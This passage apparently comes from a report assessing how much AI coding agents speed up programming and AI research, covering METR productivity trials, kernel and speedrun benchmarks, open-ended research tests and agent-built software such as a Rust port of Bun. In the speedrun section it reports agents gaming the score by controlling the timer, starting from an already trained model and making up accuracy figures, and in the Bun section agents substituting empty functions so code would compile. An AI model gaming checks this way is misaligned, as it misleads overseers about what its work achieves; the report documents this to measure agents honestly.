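Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours.

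The trial is good evidence that early-2025 models slowed these developers down, but weak evidence about anyone using the agents of late 2026, because the models behind those agents are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In preliminary tests by Becker and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these projects by itself, but it left out documentation and important tests. A model that reliably included them would leave developers with much less to clean up.

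The result may not apply to other kinds of programming either. Becker and colleagues think AI could still bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. In an AI lab, an engineer who has maintained a training framework for years resembles the developers in the trial, but a researcher writing a short script for a single experiment does not.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results six months later in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial again randomized each task, but it included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature, and developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

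The ten returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals also include no effect and a slight slowdown.

METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, although the lower pay probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

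Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more, because these were harder to describe as separate tasks.

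Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI cuts the time to half an hour on four of them and makes no difference on the other six, so all ten take 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30%. If she withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps from the trial, it will show a saving of 19%. If she withholds all four, it will show none, even though the coin flip was fair.

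Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they submitted when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the long tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and AI would look less helpful than it is.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls the data very weak evidence about the size of that increase. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup does not measure how much the tools improved, because only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they had agreed to do some of their work without AI.

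A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, examined how much the missing people and tasks could change the result. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it produced an overall speedup of about 20%, but did not present this as a best guess.

A saving of that size would, by itself, speed up AI research only slightly. If programming takes up half of researchers' time, cutting programming time by 20% is equivalent to having 11% more labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, research effort rises by about 5%, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. If coding agents have greatly accelerated AI research, they must save far more time than this, or help in ways that METR's trials could not measure.

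### Trials with coding agents

No published trial seems to have compared experienced programmers using the agents of 2026 with programmers working without AI. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* described existing productivity studies as covering only code completion and chat. This is slightly too strong, since Cursor already had an agent in METR's first trial. However, that agent did not work alone for hours.

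In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-4.1, an older model. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either the agent, which edited their code directly, or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web. Those with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

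The students who had used the agent also understood their programs much less well. When all the students then had to add features with only the chatbot's help, the agent users did not do much better than the others, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. A trial that ends when the first version works would therefore miss the added difficulty of changing the code later.

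Balepur and colleagues did not include a group without AI, partly because participants in such studies often use ChatGPT anyway. They therefore measured an agent's advantage over a weak chatbot, which may differ from its advantage over unaided work.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) compared developers working with and without AI. The 52 participants used a programming library that was new to them. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the AI group took 23 minutes and the other group took 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group's assistant used GPT-4o, and some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz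 afterwards, while the other group averaged 67%. Participants who left all the coding to the assistant finished fastest and learned the least.

A much larger trial took place in August 2026. Its registration, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), describes the design but gives no results. Stanford researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work without AI, with GitHub Copilot using a small Claude model, or with Copilot using stronger Claude models as well. They expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven tasks in an application whose source code had never been public. The researchers graded the work with hidden tests.

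This design avoids the main problems that METR had. The company switched off everyone's usual AI tools, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so being assigned to work without AI couldn't influence who showed up. The researchers chose the tasks, so participants couldn't withhold any. METR has considered using fixed tasks and randomly assigning people to groups in its next trials, but notes that volunteers might be even less willing to take part if they had to do all their work without AI.

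The researchers in the Stanford trial removed every task that the strongest available model had solved on its first attempt when given the written instructions. Programmers save the most time on such tasks, so the results may understate the value of AI in ordinary work. The programmers also spent only a day on an unfamiliar application, so the results may not apply to long-term maintenance of software they know well.

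### Work that the trials miss

METR's trials measure how long people take to do tasks they would have done anyway. The trials leave out tasks that people attempt only because AI has made them quick, such as the dependency viewer that METR staff built. Developers would not have listed such tasks before the random assignment, or would have had little reason to do them without AI. Leaving these tasks out avoids crediting AI with work of little value, but it also excludes experiments that a researcher would not have had time to program by hand.

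Measuring the time for each task also fails when a programmer runs several agents at once. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to write a tool by hand. She sets three agents to work on three similar tools and moves between them, and all three are ready after three hours. Each tool took 50% longer than by hand, but she has done six hours' work in three, so her output per hour has doubled. She could log only the minutes she gave to each tool, but developers in METR's second trial found it hard to keep track of their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

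METR also did not count the time reviewers spent on the code. An agent could save its user an hour but add two hours to a colleague's review. The added time may be substantial, since *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in the records of 718 companies that reviews took longer after agents came into use.

None of these trials followed researchers at an AI lab. Lab staff can use stronger models than the public, so they could gain more than any developers in the trials, although coding is only part of their work.

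### Felt and measured speed

The developers in METR's first trial recorded their own time on each task, and the tasks took longer with AI, but afterward they still believed that AI had made them faster. This is a serious problem for surveys, which usually ask for that kind of overall judgment.

METR's first trial does not explain the gap between perceived and measured speed, as its co-author Nate Rush acknowledged in an interview with Davison for *Does AI really make coding faster?* People may mistake ease for speed. Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, and an hour spent checking suggestions may feel shorter than an hour of writing code.

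Another workplace trial, *Dear diary* by Hadley, Butler and colleagues, found a similar but less striking mismatch. It randomly assigned engineers at a large software company to use AI tools or not for three weeks. According to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, a summary of such studies, the engineers came to rate the tools as more useful, but the company's records showed no significant difference in code changes or development time. Only 75% of participants kept to their assigned group, which would hide part of any real effect, and tools can also be useful without saving time.

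People may still overestimate the gains when they look back. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown. The respondents were not the trial's participants, and value differs from speed, but METR expects people to give lower estimates for value than for speed. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains.

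It would be wrong to correct every survey by the error from the 2025 trial, because there is no reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools. The developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for that would lower the survey's median answer from three times as fast to about twice as fast. The same uncertainty applies to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

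If people always exaggerated by the same proportion, changes in their survey answers would be more reliable than the answers themselves. In METR's survey, the estimated gain in value rose from a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 to a factor of 2 for March 2026. A constant exaggeration would cancel out, leaving an increase of about 50% over the year. METR's second trial could have tested whether the exaggeration had stayed constant, but it did not produce a reliable measure of speed to compare with developers' estimates.

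## Tests of AI agents on training code and research tasks

METR had trouble with its second trial because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Tests of agents working alone do not have this problem. A program scores the results, and researchers can repeat the same test on every new model. However, these tests measure what an agent can do by itself on a chosen task, not how much faster it makes the people who use it.

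In a typical test, the agent receives working code, a goal such as making the code run faster, and an automatic check of its results. It can change the code and run the check repeatedly until its time or money runs out. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in late 2025, on tasks that included kernels, language model training and a compiler. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many public tests like this. In MLE-Bench, for example, agents enter 75 machine learning competitions, and in PostTrainBench they have a fixed amount of time to train small language models to answer questions better.

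### Optimising a kernel

Suppose part of an image model applies a filter to a picture, halves each of the million resulting numbers, and averages them in groups of 16. An agent has to make this faster without changing the answer. It first runs a profiler, a tool that records how long each step takes. Filtering takes 4 milliseconds, halving takes 3, and averaging takes 3. A chip needs very little time to halve a number, so most of the halving step must be spent reading the numbers from memory and writing them back.

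The agent rewrites the code so that the chip averages each group as soon as the filter produces it, then halves only the averages. The result is the same, but the chip halves a sixteenth as many numbers and never stores the full million.

Next, the agent runs the old and new versions on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. They rarely match to the last digit, because chips round after each operation and the order of operations has changed. The check therefore allows a small difference, and a larger difference means the agent has made a mistake. Once the outputs agree, the agent times the new version repeatedly, since timings vary from run to run. If the whole chain now takes 5 milliseconds, the agent keeps the new version and runs the profiler again. Filtering now takes most of the time, so the agent works on that next.

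*Dream-RSI* (2026) reports that an agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a similar rewrite for a real kernel. The agent rearranged the whole chain of operations instead of trying to speed up the filtering step alone, and it moved scaling and averaging into a small final step.

An agent that always builds on the latest version of its program can get stuck with a design that has little room for improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that keeps many versions at once. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then takes earlier programs from its database and prompts language models to modify them. It compiles and scores each new version, and only the best correct ones enter the database. The selection also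 preserves variety, so a slower program with an unusual design can stay in the database and later lead to a faster one.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

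Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of that model's safety report, gives a larger speedup of 399 times for a kernel task. Such gains are possible when the starting code wastes most of a chip's capacity, but a lab's own training code has much less waste to remove.

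Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, since they all start from the same code. The multiples can still mislead, because the speedups from separate changes multiply together. An agent that finds five changes that each double the code's speed makes it 32 times as fast, and a sixth makes it 64 times as fast. Counted in doublings, Mythos Preview achieved about 5.7, the human researcher 2 and Opus 4 about 1.6. Mythos Preview's lead over the human researcher is still large, but smaller than the figures of 52 and 4 suggest.

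The comparison with people also covers only a few hours of human work. According to METR, agents in two older tests, RE-Bench and PaperBench, did better than people under short time limits and worse under long ones. A person with a few weeks might therefore achieve much more than a fourfold improvement, but Anthropic's figures do not show how large the improvement could be.

### A faster kernel in a whole training run

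Google has used AlphaEvolve on the code that trains its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its old time. If saving the other 19% shortened training by 1%, the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Making it 52 times as fast would have shortened training by about 5%, and no further speedup of this kernel could have saved much more.

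A saving of 1% can still be worth a lot of money. On a training run that keeps ten thousand chips busy for 100 days, it frees all of them for a day. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Like higher chip utilisation, both improvements have the same effect as buying slightly more hardware. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, an implementation of a standard operation called FlashAttention, by as much as 32.5%, but DeepMind's announcement does not include the speedup for the whole model.

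DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduces the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This saving in labour may matter more to a lab short of kernel specialists. However, this is a company's claim about its own product, and experts still have to deploy the improved kernel.

Gains for a whole training run can be much larger when the original code was less efficient. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of a model, according to a daily.dev summary of a later DeepMind announcement. Google's engineers had probably already made most of the improvements that would double Gemini's training speed, so the Klarna result is a poor guide to what an AI lab could gain.

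People also have to make sure that the evaluator measures the right thing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers usually began with a small run, then had to find out why its designs did worse on new data than on the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising. After starting a larger run, they had to fix new compute bottlenecks.

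### Improving code that experts have already optimised

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public project that lets outsiders test agents on heavily optimised training code. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Some ideas from the speedrun have proved useful elsewhere, including Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon was new when a contributor used it in the speedrun, and other developers have since adopted it widely.

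Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat its human baseline on the speedrun after a large automated search. Such results do not show how the agents' costs compare with people's. In July 2026, METR published a comparison that includes cost. METR ran six models on the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model.

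Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants will find some that look faster only by chance. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise.

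In early versions of the test, METR also saw the agents try to game the score by controlling the timer, starting from a model they had already trained, and making up the accuracy figure. METR then moved the timer and the accuracy check into files the agents could not edit, and added a check that each model was untrained when the timer started.

Even after these changes, some improvements only worked because the agents knew exactly where training would stop. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model when it had almost reached the target, which saved computation in the last few steps. Opus 4.8 let training run past its planned end until the model happened to reach the target. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle. A lab wants the best model for its money, so methods that only help a model reach a known target would be of little use to it.

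The maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to merge. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and the maintainer described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

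Such tests can also go wrong when a model already knows improvements from its training. METR started an earlier series of runs from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements", which it then named. Its gains came partly from memory of later records, and METR excluded these runs. None of the models seemed to know about any record later than the one from March 2026.

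### What an agent can do for the price of a researcher

METR uses these results to estimate each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The measure only works if the agent runs out of improvements sooner than people do, because an agent that was better at every budget would have no horizon.

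To estimate the cost of human speedups, METR interviewed two frequent contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind all the records. Each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. With this estimate, the expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

With $3,300, a person would make training about 1.3% faster, and Opus 4.8 did the same. With $10,000, the person would reach about 4%, but Opus 4.8 reached only about 1.5%. Running the same agent a second time would probably not double its gain, since it would look for the same kinds of improvement and find most of them already made.

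The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the horizons change a great deal with it:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on its progress. The test could understate agents' ability because the starting code already contained some improvements made by agents, and because METR's own software caused the agents to run many wasteful experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. However, METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have increased the agents' largest speedup. The test could also overstate agents' ability if OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models on the speedrun, and neither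 company has disclosed whether it does.

METR did not test people working with agents, which is how labs mostly use them. The newsletter article *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* points out that METR also did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

The interviews also bear on the dispute about what holds research back. The two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. Most of their time went to ideas that failed, while implementing a good one could take as little as ten minutes, so an agent that only wrote the code faster would have saved them little time. But a speedrun experiment takes less than two minutes of training, so it is not surprising that they had plenty of compute, and their experience tells us little about a lab whose experiments occupy thousands of chips.

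### Research questions without a fixed score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gave agents more freedom than the speedrun did. Claude agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, some of which were wrong. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers that the agents closed. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a result of 70% would close half the gap.

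Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their experiments themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents would do without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for chips. The researchers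 who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

The agents did nearly all the engineering by themselves. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and prepared complete papers. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

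The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents gave up on them after small, poorly designed experiments. The agent working on the question about tables abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that no method of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

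The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of looking for a better approach, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the question about tables, although it ran in software made by its own developer. It had the opposite problem with money, using up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that trying out ideas, so it had little left to test the best one properly.

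This is good evidence that these agents could not do the research on their own, but it does not show how far behind people they were. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and nobody tested what a good researcher could do in six days. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They argue that more time would not have changed the result much, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, and the agents had not used the resources they had.

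### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested one part of research judgment on a much smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher using Claude had pursued an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given information about how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

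Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these figures do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% on poor steps and 20% on strong ones, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's steps were poor.

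The second set of moments also helps to check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions. If it had, they should have won more than 20% of those comparisons. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore some evidence of better judgment, although each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. That judgment is harder to use during a session, because Anthropic knew only afterwards which steps had been mistakes, and a researcher still at work does not know when to follow Claude's suggestion instead of her own.

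### Which parts of research have automatic checks

By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on all of Anthropic's automatically scored tests of AI research, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*. Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still rated the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 well below the company's human researchers and engineers. The tests had become too easy before the models could replace these staff, partly because automatic scores cover only some of the work the staff do.

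A program can easily check whether a kernel is faster and still correct, whether a small model trains faster, or whether a bug fix passes its tests. It can also check whether an agent has reproduced a published result, which is the task in the CORE-Bench benchmark. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench in 2024 and reached the top of its scale fifteen months later.

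Some other results are easy to score but expensive to obtain. METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it can see how well a new pretraining method works in a frontier model. An agent can time a kernel hundreds of times a day but cannot repeat a training run that often. Labs can test the method on small models first, but the usefulness of those tests depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. For this kind of research, agents could make compute scarcer by producing more ideas that need testing.

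No comparable check exists for whether a question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it, or when to give up on an approach. Chan and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering, not how well AI systems generate and rank research ideas. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Such predictions could save compute, but they only help with ideas whose value a benchmark can measure.

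AI reviewers could eventually provide a score for the rest. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. Both papers were bad, so this does not show that the reviewer could recognise a good one. If it could, labs could use its verdicts to train agents by reinforcement learning, much as they now use tests to train coding agents.

Labs may also make a lot of progress without solving this problem. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at the leading labs depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a predefined score.

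## Training frameworks, databases and tools built by coding agents

Most tests of agents start from a program that already works, but AI labs also need new systems. In 2026, several teams described how agents had built or rewritten software of a hundred thousand lines or more. These case reports are weaker evidence than experiments, because the teams chose promising projects and people rarely publish failures. Still, they include details that benchmark scores leave out, such as what the people did and how they checked that the result worked.

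### Why these systems take so long to build

A training framework has to keep thousands of chips working together. At each training step it combines the corrections they compute, so one slow chip holds up the rest. Chips also break during long runs, so the framework has to save progress and restart from the last save.

Some faults do not stop the program. Suppose the framework is meant to average the corrections from a thousand chips but always leaves one out. The model still trains, slightly worse, with no error message. An engineer may notice days later that the results are a little disappointing, and the cause could be the data, the settings or any part of the code.

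A database has to stay correct while many programs write to it at once. If two programs each read that 10 experiments have finished, add one and write back 11, the count is one too low. The database must prevent this without making every program wait for all the others. If the power fails halfway through a change, the database must keep either the whole change or none of it. Bugs often depend on exact timing or unusual data, so ordinary tests miss them. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026) cites a testing tool that found 35 logic bugs in five database systems. One of the bugs had been in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, for 20 years.

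Internal tools, such as a web page that compares training runs, are usually easy to write, but a lab needs many of them. Forty tools that take two days each add up to 80 working days, and the people who could write them usually have more urgent work. An agent can write each one separately, and the person who asked for it can often see immediately whether it works.

### Translating half a million lines

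The best-documented large build is a translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had agents translate all 535,496 lines.

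Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Agents then worked out which part of the program should release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, he ran the same procedure on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

Translating Bun from Zig to Rust took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code ran at that point. Agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Eleven days after the start, the Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, roughly 60,000 tests with more than a million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so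 they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions.

Sumner was the only engineer. For most of the eleven days he monitored about 50 automated workflows, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When he asked for code that compiled, the agents put empty functions in place of those that would not compile. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

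The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At 2,000 hours a year and the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun, their work would have cost $900,000, so the agents were about five times cheaper and more than thirty times faster. But Sumner says "We never would've done that", because without agents his team would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. The benefit of the port is therefore a more reliable program rather than three engineer-years of saved labour. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks.

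The port from Zig to Rust also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line of Zig checked a condition and, as a side effect, added a file to a list. The equivalent Rust line is left out of the version that users receive, so the program stopped adding the file, and web pages in some projects no longer updated properly during development. Another fault arose because an agent had written 64 as a placeholder for a limit that was 2,048 in the original code, and large projects exceeded the lower limit.

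The eleven days cover the work up to merging, not to a finished release. Nearly eight weeks after Sumner merged the code, most users could still get it only as a preview. In the meantime, Claude had carried out 11 rounds of security review, and the team had begun testing Bun's parsers around the clock with generated input. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found a matching version number in his own copy.

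Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its models before its public release, so he had a strong incentive to present the port favourably. He also published the commit history, the faults and the cost, which makes his account easier to check than most.

### Building a compiler and a deep-learning library

A translation inherits its design from the original program. In early 2026, Carlini gave agents the harder job of writing a C compiler from scratch (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). It had to be good enough to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. They had no internet access, although the model had probably learned from a lot of compiler code in training.

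Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He did not guide the agents' individual steps. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. The Linux kernel, however, was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

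He solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the script could narrow it down further. Different agents could then look for different bugs at the same time.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites and could build a working Linux kernel for three types of chip. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Even with all optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all of them off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing features.

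Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. He was generally impressed, according to a summary by Willison (2026), but concluded that agents automate implementation and make design more important.

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning library that agents built at Nvidia. Such a library is the layer of software beneath a training framework. It carries out basic operations on tables of numbers, computes the corrections for a model's parameters and manages the chip's memory. In about two months, the agents wrote roughly 200,000 lines of code, including 54,000 lines of tests. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes or run the tests.

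The agents could compare selected operations with PyTorch, the library that most researchers use. They wrote the project's own tests as they went, often after a failure. In one case, a model trained normally at first, but its errors began to grow after many steps. The program had been reusing chip memory without clearing it, so leftover numbers got into the corrections. A test that runs each operation once would not find this fault, so the agents added tests that train for many steps.

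VibeTensor trained three small models successfully but took between 1.7 and 6.2 times as long as PyTorch. Several of the kernels that the agents wrote were faster than PyTorch's, one of them by a factor of 6.3. But the agents had also added a lock for safety that lets only one gradient computation run at a time, which can leave fast kernels idle. Xu and colleagues call this a "Frankenstein" effect, in which individually reasonable parts combine into a slow system.

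VibeTensor processed 1.7 times as much data per second on four chips as on one, with the same amount of work per chip. Perfect scaling would have given four times as much. Xu and colleagues describe the library as a research prototype not tuned for speed and advise against using it in production, so its slowness doesn't show the limit of what agents could build. Still, the results show that a library can compute the right answers and be too slow to be of much use to a lab whose chips are scarce.

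### Databases that agents wrote

In April 2026, a programmer named Malis began using coding agents to rebuild PostgreSQL in Rust. His post *pgrust* reports that after two weeks the rebuild had 250,000 lines of code and passed a third of PostgreSQL's roughly 50,000 regression tests, each of which runs a query and compares the output with the correct output. Malis opened a separate agent session for each file of failing tests, as he explains in *Postgres in Rust*, and ran up to 20 sessions at once.

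The subscriptions for this cost $1,600 a month, according to *rewrite pg in rust*, a critique of the project. The share of tests that passed rose to 67% by late April and 96% in early May. But Malis archived that code in June, and the implementation that passed all 46,066 queries was a newer one.

The project also announced that an unreleased version was 50% faster than PostgreSQL on TPC-C, a standard benchmark with many small simultaneous transactions, and about 300 times faster on analytical queries. Outsiders could not check these figures without access to that version. The regression results also do not show that the database is reliable, since it could return the right output for every query and still lose data in a power failure.

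*Demonstrating GenDB* (2026) provides better measurements for a narrower task, in which agents wrote only the code that answers queries, specialised for one set of data and queries. On TPC-H, a standard analytical benchmark, the agents needed 91 minutes and $14 to produce code that was faster than every established system in the comparison. Their code also beat those systems on a second benchmark with randomly generated queries, which the model is unlikely to have known from training. The answers were checked against those of an existing database, and the check was repeated with different data and query values.

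A specialised engine has an advantage over a general one because it can leave out everything its users do not need. Each engine also costs so little that it might become practical for a lab to have one for each of its large datasets.

Trusting a database written by agents is harder than getting them to write it. *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components* (2026) argues that methods developed over decades for making databases correct do not transfer easily to systems that agents write. It proposes putting agents' code inside an established database, in places where a mistake cannot corrupt the answers. For example, a database estimates how many rows a query will match before choosing how to run it. A bad estimate makes the query slow but does not change its result, so an agent could write this part safely.

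GenDB-V instead has agents prove mathematically that their code returns a permitted answer for every valid database. The proof requires an exact definition of a permitted answer, which the project's researchers checked against PostgreSQL, so the new engine still depends on an existing database to define correct behaviour.

### Searching for better algorithms

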